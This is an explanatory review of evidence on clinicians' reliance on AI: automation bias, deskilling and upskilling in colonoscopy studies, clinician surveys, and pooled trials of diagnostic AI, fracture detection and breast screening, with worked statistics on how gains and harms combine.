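Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, separates two kinds of work that a clinician may hand over to a machine. One is the reasoning itself, such as recalling or ranking possible diagnoses. The other is judging whether the reasoning is good enough and whether the AI's output fits the patient. A clinician who hands over the ranking but still judges the result can catch a mistake, whereas one who hands over both probably can't. Greengrass argues that evaluations based on the immediate decision miss this difference. The framework is theoretical and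 presents no new data, but it explains why a high score with AI is poor evidence that the clinician reasoned well.

A low score can also have more than one explanation. A physician in the Pakistan study who received a planted error might have accepted it without thinking, or might have weighed the evidence carefully and still been persuaded. Either would lose marks, but only uncritical acceptance is automation bias in the usual sense.

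In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians' marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose by about 15 percentage points when they revised their answers after seeing the model's analysis. Judging by the overall gain, their marks for everything else, mostly the evidence for and against each diagnosis, rose by only about five. The AI improved their conclusions more than their written arguments. Some physicians may have adopted a better conclusion without working through the case for it, and others may have seen no need to rewrite reasons that were already sound.

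The transcripts are just as hard to interpret. Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 asked the model nothing beyond the required steps, yet all 14 changed at least one answer after reading its analysis. In the rheumatology trial, half of the students given the model asked it no follow-up questions. Agreeing with a good suggestion without discussion can be sensible, so these figures do not show that anyone accepted the model's suggestions uncritically.

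People also don't consistently work faster with a language model, as they might if they relied on it instead of reasoning for themselves. The rheumatology students averaged 505 seconds per case with the model and 287 without it. The simulated consultations in Spain took about 11% longer with the assistant. In the 2023 trial, physicians with GPT-4 were slightly quicker, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Time is a crude measure of this reliance, because typing questions and reading answers also take time.

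In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that students may end up with shallower knowledge if they receive fluent answers they have not had to work out. Greengrass proposes investigating such effects in clinicians by recording how much of the reasoning they do themselves while using the AI, then testing them later without it.

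## Do clinicians lose skills, or never gain them, when AI does part of the work?

The Polish endoscopists mentioned earlier found fewer adenomas when working without AI than they had before their centres adopted it, but later studies in Norway and Japan found no such fall. None of the three studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it is still unclear whether AI erodes skill. There is less evidence about trainees, but in a small comparison, endoscopists trained with AI did better than those trained without it.

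### What a proper test needs

A drop in clinicians' unaided performance after they start using AI is convincing evidence of deskilling only if researchers also measure the change over the same months in clinicians who never use AI. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 30% of unaided colonoscopies before they start using AI and 25% six months later. If colleagues without AI go from 30% to 27% over the same period, perhaps because the clinics are seeing younger patients, only two of the five lost percentage points can be due to AI, though all five would look like deskilling without the comparison group. Ideally, researchers would also decide at random who gets the AI, so that the two groups are similar at the start.

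The timing of the second test also matters. Researchers can test clinicians without the AI while they still use it on other days, or after it has been permanently removed. A clinician used to prompts might search less carefully on a day without them, but recover within weeks of the AI's removal. A decline that lasted for months after removal would be closer to what most people mean by a lost skill.

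### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four centres to compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before polyp-detection software arrived in late 2021 with those from the three months after. The later colonoscopies took place on days when the software was off, because the centres were in a randomised trial that switched it on or off by date. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

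The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before AI (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference is −6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to −1.6. Anyone can check that interval from the counts, using the standard error of a difference between two proportions:

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.0229, or 2.29 percentage points

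Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.5 points on either side of the difference, which reproduces the published interval.

Nineteen doctors did all 1,443 colonoscopies, but this formula treats each one as if a different doctor had done it. Some doctors find adenomas far more often than others. If the best detectors had done a larger share of the colonoscopies in the earlier period, the overall rate would have fallen later without anybody getting worse. To account for this, Budzyń and colleagues also ran a regression that gave each endoscopist their own baseline and adjusted for the patient's age and sex. In that analysis, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). A change in which doctors did the colonoscopies is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

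The regression appears to assume that every endoscopist's odds of finding an adenoma changed by the same factor, but the subgroup results suggest otherwise. The adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. At their earlier rates, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients and the men in about 13 more. The women therefore accounted for two thirds of the shortfall, though they did only about a quarter of the colonoscopies. There is no obvious reason for an endoscopist's sex to matter, and large falls in one or two individuals could have produced the pattern. If endoscopists did change by different amounts, the published interval is too narrow for a claim about endoscopists in general.

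Detection fell at all four centres, by 12.1, 8.4, 3.8 and 0.8 percentage points, calculated from the reported counts. Chance would produce about this much variation between centres in samples of this size. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls. The researchers told The Hospitalist that this surprised them, but they acknowledge in the paper that it could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three. That would explain why detection fell furthest at those two centres, but not why it fell at all four, because nobody had picked the centres for their high rates.

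### Different patients, busier clinics

The date determined whether the software was used, so doctors probably did not choose which patients got it. Doctors often make that choice with new tools, which can make the remaining patients look worse or better than earlier patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later unaided patients had been randomised to an AI-off day. Even if they had, randomisation would make them comparable only with the patients who had AI in the same months, not with patients seen before AI was introduced.

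The later patients were younger than the earlier ones, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and more of them were men (45.4% compared with 38.0%). Budzyń and colleagues emphasise that men have more adenomas, so having more men should have raised the detection rate. But the younger age would have lowered it, and age matters more, since the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Adjusting for both hardly changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 before the adjustment and 0.69 after it.

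This adjustment was fairly crude. It grouped patients only as over or under 60, so patients of 61 and 79 counted as the same age. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The patients may also have changed in ways the records missed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas than the ones seen more quickly.

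The clinics also appear to have become much busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the extra work could have tired or rushed doctors, lowering detection even if the AI had no effect.

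Workload probably rose by less than these numbers imply. The study covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones took up time that the endoscopists would otherwise have spent on screening. In the earlier period, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies, totals that are very unlikely to be so close by chance. If the researchers took about 200 from each centre, part of the apparent increase comes from the sampling.

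Data on withdrawal time would have helped a great deal to explain the fall in detection, but Budzyń and colleagues had none. Endoscopists do most of their searching while they withdraw the instrument, and those who take longer tend to find more. Hurry would be a poor explanation if withdrawal time had stayed the same, but if it had shortened only on AI-off days, a change in habits would be more likely than a general rise in workload.

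### Lost ability or less effort

Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues argue that a gradual drift in skill is unlikely to explain their result, because experienced endoscopists would not change much in so short a time. If they are right, the same reasoning also counts against a rapid loss of ability from AI.

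A drop in attention on AI-off days fits the timing better. The researchers suggest something similar, that clinicians who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the cause is inattention or lost skill, but inattention should be easier to reverse.

The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, a secondary result, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a fall of about 20%, close to the fall of about 21% in the detection rate, but the average was too variable for the study to rule out chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats another published objection, that a real loss of skill should have made the secondary results fall significantly. The similar size of the two falls weakens this objection.

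Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, give the critics a better argument. The endoscopists found an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after. But these growths tend to be larger, so even a careless search may find them. They are also rare, and the interval around the difference includes a fall of nearly half.

Aviation offers some guide to which skills might decline first, but the sources disagree. In reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite a study that found heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. Margondai and colleagues cite another in which pilots' manual skills were largely intact, but they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. In the Polish study, doctors still reached the far end of the bowel in about 99% of unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced,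 so any decline was in searching the bowel rather than handling the instrument.

### Fewer adenomas even with the AI on

In the later period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies (25.3%) on days when the AI was on. That rate was about three percentage points higher than on days when it was off in the same months, although the counts are compatible with anything from 1.5 points lower to 7.5 points higher. It was also about three points lower than the same doctors' rate before the software was introduced. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma with AI were 20% lower than in the earlier period, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02).

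Across days with and without AI, the adenoma detection rate was 24.0% after the centres adopted AI, down from 28.4%. The simplest explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that busier doctors found fewer of them, and that the software made up part of the difference when it was on. Deskilling would produce the same pattern if the software only partly compensated for the doctors' poorer searching. The study cannot separate these explanations. A fifth centre working without AI over the same winter would have helped, because its patients would have changed too.

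Budzyń and colleagues add that deskilling could cause randomised trials to exaggerate AI's benefit. In many of these trials, the same endoscopists work with AI for some patients and without it for others. If using AI makes them worse at working without it, the trials compare AI with an artificially low standard. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists working unaided in each trial had been using AI.

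### The letters

In one of three letters the journal printed about the study in December 2025, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the endoscopists may have been reallocating their skills. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and put more effort into other parts. An endoscopist with AI might spend less time scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what a growth is. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals maintain the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them.

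If that had happened, something else should have improved. Budzyń and colleagues found no improvement in anything they measured, but they measured little that would show one. They had no data on how much of the bowel wall the doctors inspected or how well the doctors judged the growths they found.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another of the letters, think the study may have underestimated the harm because its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer and are harder to see than ordinary adenomas. They also point to a laboratory study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, as if the endoscopists were waiting for the software to mark something. A bad habit could plausibly begin this way, but the eye movements were recorded with the AI running, so they cannot show whether the habit continues when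 it is off.

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss could be greater for serrated lesions. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect was real. They also wrote that detection fell once AI "was withdrawn", which is misleading because the centres were still using it on other days.

### Norway, after the AI had gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by a Norwegian team, followed 13 endoscopists who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

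| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start in an analysis that adjusted for differences between endoscopists but not between their patients. The odds ratio was 0.93 for the experienced endoscopists (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the inexperienced ones (0.79 to 1.34). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside both intervals, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely, at least among the experienced doctors. A smaller loss is possible. The inexperienced doctors' patients were older in the last phase, and so more likely to have polyps, which could have hidden some loss.

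The two studies may be compatible. They share an author, Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo. The Norwegian paper suggests that deskilling may occur while doctors are using AI and disappear after they stop. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some disliked its sound alerts. The studies also used different measures, so a doctor who had started to overlook very small adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one.

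Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one had no group that went without AI throughout. This is a particular problem for the inexperienced endoscopists, because their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and practice alone might have improved their performance in that time. Their unchanged odds could mean that they had already stopped improving when the study began, or that they would have improved more without AI. Three of these seven endoscopists also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result depends mostly on the other four.

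### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the same doctors worked both with and without it throughout, as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when a doctor does better than a set standard and falls when the doctor does worse.

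Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced continued to improve without it, and the others stayed about the same. Doctors selected for high detection rates would tend to have lower rates later because of regression to the mean, so the lack of a decline in the high-detection group is more reassuring.

Over three years, the doctors could also have improved for other reasons, such as practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill from using AI. Nobody in the study was a beginner. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls the results reassuring but warns of possible bias because the research team included developers of the software.

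The study led to a separate dispute about whether the detection rate is the right measure. It counts a colonoscopy as a success if the doctor finds one tiny adenoma, whatever else the doctor misses. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found more cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

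In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. Dividing by the 2,356 patients in each group gives high-grade adenomas in 3.4% and 3.1%, a much smaller gap than the published 4.6% and 3.0%. The difference in cancers still needs explaining. The cancers averaged 2 cm across, and the team argues that doctors would be unlikely to miss growths of that size with or without AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had not captured. This seems the more likely explanation, but it also shows that matching can leave important differences between groups, which weakens the study's reassuring result as well.

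### Can trainees learn from the AI?

A trainee who sees the software mark hundreds of polyps might learn to recognize them or come to rely on the marks. Researchers have to test trainees without the software to find out which.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did unaided after training.

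| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Typical withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The AI-trained doctors did better on every measure in the table. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned to inspect the bowel more closely because of frequent alerts during training. Their longer withdrawal time fits that explanation, although withdrawal data were missing for 38% of the patients.

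The paper gives a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the difference in adenoma detection, but that interval reflects the 6,000 patients and doesn't account for variation among only six doctors. In Norway, the seven inexperienced endoscopists had detection rates between 22% and 46% before they had used any AI. If the six doctors here varied as much, two groups of three would typically differ by around five points even with identical training. The doctors also weren't assigned to their training at random. The study is a reason to take seriously the idea that AI can teach doctors, but it can't show that the AI made these doctors better.

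The Norwegian results are less encouraging about AI as a teaching tool. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while using the AI, but after adjusting for differences between endoscopists, the researchers found no clear evidence that any of the gain lasted once the AI was removed.

A randomised trial of software engineers shows how researchers could test this more directly. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 engineers carried out a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz about the task afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

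This is a simple form of upskilling inhibition. Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, the study is stronger evidence of cause than any of the colonoscopy studies, but it covers only one short task and one quiz. Medical trainees see similar cases for years, with supervisors who ask them questions, and could catch up or fall further behind.

Experience with calculators suggests that AI assistance need not erode skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, while a language model can also compose the argument. By that distinction, polyp-detection software is more like a calculator than a chatbot is, so studies of it may be a poor guide to what happens to a student who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis. This argument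 is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it properly.

### Fear of losing skills

Surveys of clinicians' opinions are much easier to carry out than these studies and produce much larger numbers. Lenharo reports that in a 2026 survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These percentages are easy to mistake for the share of clinicians who have lost skills.

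Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed specialists who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes. They invited 150 people through professional networks in ten countries, and 118 replied. Of these, 73% were concerned that routine AI use would erode their existing skills, and 83% that it would keep trainees from developing their own. But 87% thought AI had real clinical potential in their field, so most of those who were concerned also saw potential in the technology.

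The wording may have raised the agreement rates, because each question was a statement to agree or disagree with, and people tend to agree with such statements. At least 70% of respondents agreed with 11 of the 12. The exception was the statement about already being familiar with automation bias, at only 38%. After reading a definition, 81% considered it clinically relevant. The researchers take this as evidence that specialists recognise the problem but lack the vocabulary for it. It may also be that people readily endorse a risk they have just read about.

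Marchi and Corbetta state that they measured perceptions and collected no data on anyone's performance. In most of the ten countries, AI was still rare in this specialty or only just arriving, so most respondents cannot have been describing a loss they had seen. Their answers are better evidence of what doctors would accept. For example, 78% considered it important to monitor doctors' unaided results after AI is introduced.

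## What has been pooled, and what do the averages hide?

Researchers have pooled many studies of whether clinicians do better with AI than without it. The averages mostly favour AI, and so do some large trials in breast screening and colonoscopy. But an average combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can favour AI even if wrong advice does serious harm.

### Five trials of decision support

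*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) is a meta-analysis of five randomised trials comparing diagnosis with and without AI. Trials can measure accuracy in several ways, so the reviewers converted each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). The pooled value was 0.182 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of this size would move a clinician from the middle of the unaided group to about its 57th percentile.

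This result is fragile, because removing the trial with the largest effect lowers the estimate to 0.143, with an interval that includes zero. The trials' results also varied more than chance would explain (I² = 68.6%). The reviewers' prediction interval, the range of effects to expect in a new setting, runs from −0.24 to 0.60, so the effect could be harmful in some settings.

The reviewers still rated the certainty of the evidence "moderate" on GRADE, a standard four-level scale. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and normally drops one level for each serious problem. They marked it down for two problems, inconsistent results and a heavy concentration on radiology and East Asia, which would usually make it "low".

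Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The total of 12,657 participants adds thousands of patients to 58 physicians, so it greatly overstates how many clinicians the trials tested. Four of the trials have a pooled effect of 0.381, and the fifth, by far the smallest, has an effect of 0.022. The fifth trial would need about half the weight to produce the overall figure of 0.182. The paper describes its largest trial as a study of chest X-rays, but the matching reference is a paper on brain haemorrhage. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence even for a small average benefit.

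### Fractures on X-rays

Studies of fracture detection are easier to combine because the question is always whether an X-ray shows a fracture. *Enhanced fracture detection on radiographs with AI assistance for clinicians* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 studies in which clinicians read X-rays with and without AI. Sensitivity rose from 77% to 87% with AI, and specificity from 88% to 92%.

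Accuracy improved in all 26 studies, by 2 to 13 percentage points, so the average benefit in these tests is probably real. Its size in practice is less certain because results varied widely even within subgroups of similar studies, and Qin and colleagues rated eight studies at high risk of bias. Eleven studies also used equal numbers of X-rays with and without fractures, which is unlikely to match the mix in a hospital.

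In a simple average across the studies, clinicians were 81% accurate alone and 88% accurate with AI. The AI alone averaged 87% in the 23 studies that reported its accuracy. The clinicians may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes and accepted others, but the pooled figures cannot show how often they did either. Margondai and colleagues cite a broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments as evidence that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

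Better accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes clinicians make. In one of the 26 studies, five readers looked for fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. With AI, their overall accuracy rose by three points because their false alarms fell from 96 to 43, even though their missed fractures rose from 67 to 87.

### Workload questionnaires

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of workload and burnout among clinicians using AI. Bang could pool some of the results because the studies shared validated questionnaires. The most common was the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure and effort, among other things.

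However, a shared questionnaire was not enough by itself. Bang set out to pool only studies of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and had two or three studies for each outcome. Clinicians reported less effort with the software (standardised mean difference −1.29, 95% confidence interval −2.16 to −0.42), and their odds of burnout were about half as high as before (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). Most of these clinicians had volunteered to try the software early, and few of the studies had a control group.

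Bang did not pool the studies of imaging AI or decision support because the tools and designs differed too much. The studies' results also conflicted. Workload scores rose from 43 to 57 with a sepsis alert in a children's emergency department, whereas another paediatric decision tool roughly halved mental demand in a simulation.

None of the 21 studies measured automation bias with a validated tool. Lyell and colleagues linked missed prescriptions to lower cognitive load, so a lighter workload is not evidence against automation bias.

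### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence of benefit from a single trial comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks that showed suspicious areas.

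The radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equally common in the two groups (772 and 765), and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reports the interval cancers, those that came to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just met that criterion. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without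 it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

MASAI tested a whole way of organising screening, so it can't isolate the AI's effect on a radiologist's judgement. Its designers wanted the AI's scores to influence radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was rare among low-scoring mammograms, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was more common among high-scoring ones.

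The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman whose mammogram the software scored in roughly the top 1%, apart from obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were not simply obeying the software. This is reassuring about false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues do not report detection separately for cancers that the software scored low.

Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40), against the overall trend. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that does not support the idea that AI tends to give lobular cancers low scores. But if the software did miss one type of cancer more often and falsely reassured radiologists about it, the result would look like this, and the overall detection rate could still improve.

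### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine practice

Trials of polyp-detection software disagree more. Five of the larger ones are in the table.

| Trial | Patients | What the trial measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 685 | Adenoma detection rate | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Another early trial | 1,058 | Adenoma detection rate | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Karsenti and colleagues | 2,015 | Adenoma detection rate | 33.7% | 37.5% |
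| German outpatient trial | 914 | Adenoma detection rate | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Spanish trial | 3,213 | Detection of advanced growths | 34.6% | 34.8% |

Sánchez describes the first two trials. In Repici and colleagues' trial, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, which are less likely than larger ones to become cancer. Karsenti and colleagues tested the software in routine colonoscopy at a single centre. Healio (2023) reports their estimated gain as 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 8.1).

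The German trial, which ReachMD describes, had ten examiners who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies. It found no significant difference, but its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of nearly eight, so they don't contradict the result from Karsenti and colleagues. The Spanish trial was larger, and all its patients had had a positive stool test. According to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*, AI made no difference to the detection of either advanced growths or adenomas in general.

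Two other randomised trials also found no significant gain in adenoma detection. One, reported in The Hospitalist, tested a system called EndoVigilant. The other, reported by Maas and colleagues in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, had 497 patients in Europe and Canada. Endoscopists in that trial did find more sessile serrated lesions, the flat growths discussed earlier, when they used AI.

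Ladabaum and colleagues ran a pragmatic trial at Stanford, testing AI under ordinary working conditions. They compared detection before and after one site introduced the software, using other sites as controls, and found no gain. They suggest that the software may have helped endoscopists find more growths in the parts of the bowel they exposed, but that other changes cancelled the benefit. For example, some endoscopists may have dismissed growths they would otherwise have investigated.

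Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues later surveyed and interviewed the endoscopists to look for an explanation, in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*. They note that several other pragmatic trials had also failed to reproduce the gains from randomised trials. If Ladabaum and colleagues are right that opposing effects cancelled out, the software changed what endoscopists did even though the average stayed the same.

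### How gains and losses combine

A simple formula shows how help and harm can produce one average. Let *e* be the share of cases on which the AI is wrong. Let *b* be the gain in clinicians' accuracy when it is right, and *h* the loss when it is wrong. Both are in percentage points, compared with how the clinicians would do on the same cases without AI. Then:

net effect = (1 − *e*)·*b* − *e*·*h*

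Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. These figures are invented, but a large gap is plausible when clinicians already do well without advice and so have little room to improve.

| AI error rate | Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 2.0 | +2.75 |
| 11.1% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 12.0 | −8.5 |
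| 50% | 2.5 | 20.0 | −17.5 |

The net effect is zero when (1 − *e*)·*b* equals *e*·*h*, which happens at an error rate of *b*/(*b* + *h*). Here that is 5/45, or about 11%. The clinicians respond to advice the same way in every row, and only the AI's error rate changes.

Real clinicians may not be so consistent. If frequent errors make them warier, *h* will be smaller at high error rates. The formula also gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall equal weight, so applying it separately to patients with and without the disease is more informative.

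The error rate can differ greatly between patients who have a disease and those who don't. In breast screening, software can be right about nearly all women because nearly all of them are healthy, and still miss many cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian data to examine the version of the software used in MASAI. That version gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A lower score was not always a miss, since in MASAI the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or 9. But the error rate among women with cancer was probably much higher than a figure for all women would suggest.

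### Many planted errors, or only an average

Laboratory studies usually contain far more AI errors than clinicians would meet in practice, so their overall averages are a poor guide to results in a hospital. For the invented clinicians above, the average effect would be a loss of 17.5 points in a study where half the AI's advice was wrong, but a gain of 2.75 points in a hospital where 5% of it was wrong.

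If a laboratory study reports *b* and *h* separately, a hospital can combine them with its own software's error rate to get an approximate answer.

Conversely, a trial that reports only a positive average effect gives readers almost no information about how clinicians behave when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and correct advice raises accuracy by 5 points, wrong advice would have to lower accuracy by 95 points to cancel the benefit.

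The average improvement in the fracture studies could hide serious automation bias. The AI was wrong about 13% of the time, and clinicians' accuracy improved by about 6.5 points. That average would result if clinicians gained 7.5 points from correct advice and lost nothing from wrong advice. It would also result if they gained 12 points from correct advice and lost 30 from wrong advice, which would be a serious automation bias.

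Researchers could learn more from completed trials. The MASAI team did not run the software on the control group's mammograms, but could do so now if the images are still available. They could then compare how many of the low-scoring cancers, including those that appeared between screening rounds, radiologists had found in each group. If radiologists found fewer in the AI group, false reassurance would be a likely cause, although most of those mammograms also had only one reader instead of two.

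A pooled analysis can also report help and harm separately if the original studies record both. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals diagnosed each case, saw advice from a simulated AI and then answered again. Average accuracy rose by 3.5 points according to the results section, but by two according to the abstract.

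Because the researchers had recorded participants' first answers, they could also count harmful switches and missed opportunities. The paper's text and table give slightly different pooled figures for these. Converted into rough proportions, they suggest that participants abandoned a correct first answer about 15% to 20% of the time when the AI was wrong, and kept a wrong one about 60% to 65% of the time when the AI was right. Ignoring good advice was therefore the more common failure in these experiments, as in the Kenyan clinics. Although the six experiments shared a protocol, and the AI was right about 80% of the time in at least five of them, the gain in accuracy ranged from about one point to nine, more variation than chance would explain.

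## Why can the studies of harm not be pooled?

Reviewers cannot sensibly pool most studies of harm because the studies measure different quantities, and an average of different quantities does not estimate anything. Wide variation between results is a smaller problem, because statisticians have a standard method for averaging results that vary. However, even when every study measures the same thing, the average may be of little use to a hospital.

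### Averaging three results

Suppose three research teams each measure how far clinicians' accuracy falls when AI advice is wrong, compared with their accuracy on the same cases without AI. The teams find drops of 5, 20 and 60 percentage points. Each result has a standard error of 5 points, which is roughly how far chance would typically move it.

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook that many systematic reviewers use as their manual, describe a very common way of weighting each study:

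weight = 1 / (standard error)²

All three weights here are 1/25, so the weighted average equals the simple average, −28.3 points. A fixed-effect analysis takes this average as its pooled estimate, usually on the assumption that all three teams were estimating one true effect, and gives a 95% confidence interval of −34.0 to −22.7. None of the three results is inside that interval.

The next step is to check whether chance could explain the spread. Q adds up the squared distances between the results and their average, each divided by the squared standard error:

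Q = (23.3² + 8.3² + 31.7²) / 25 = 64.7

If the three studies had the same true effect, Q would be about 2 on average, which is the number of studies minus one. I² expresses the excess as a percentage:

I² = (64.7 − 2) / 64.7 = 97%

About 97% of the variation between the results therefore comes from real differences between the studies, and about 3% from chance.

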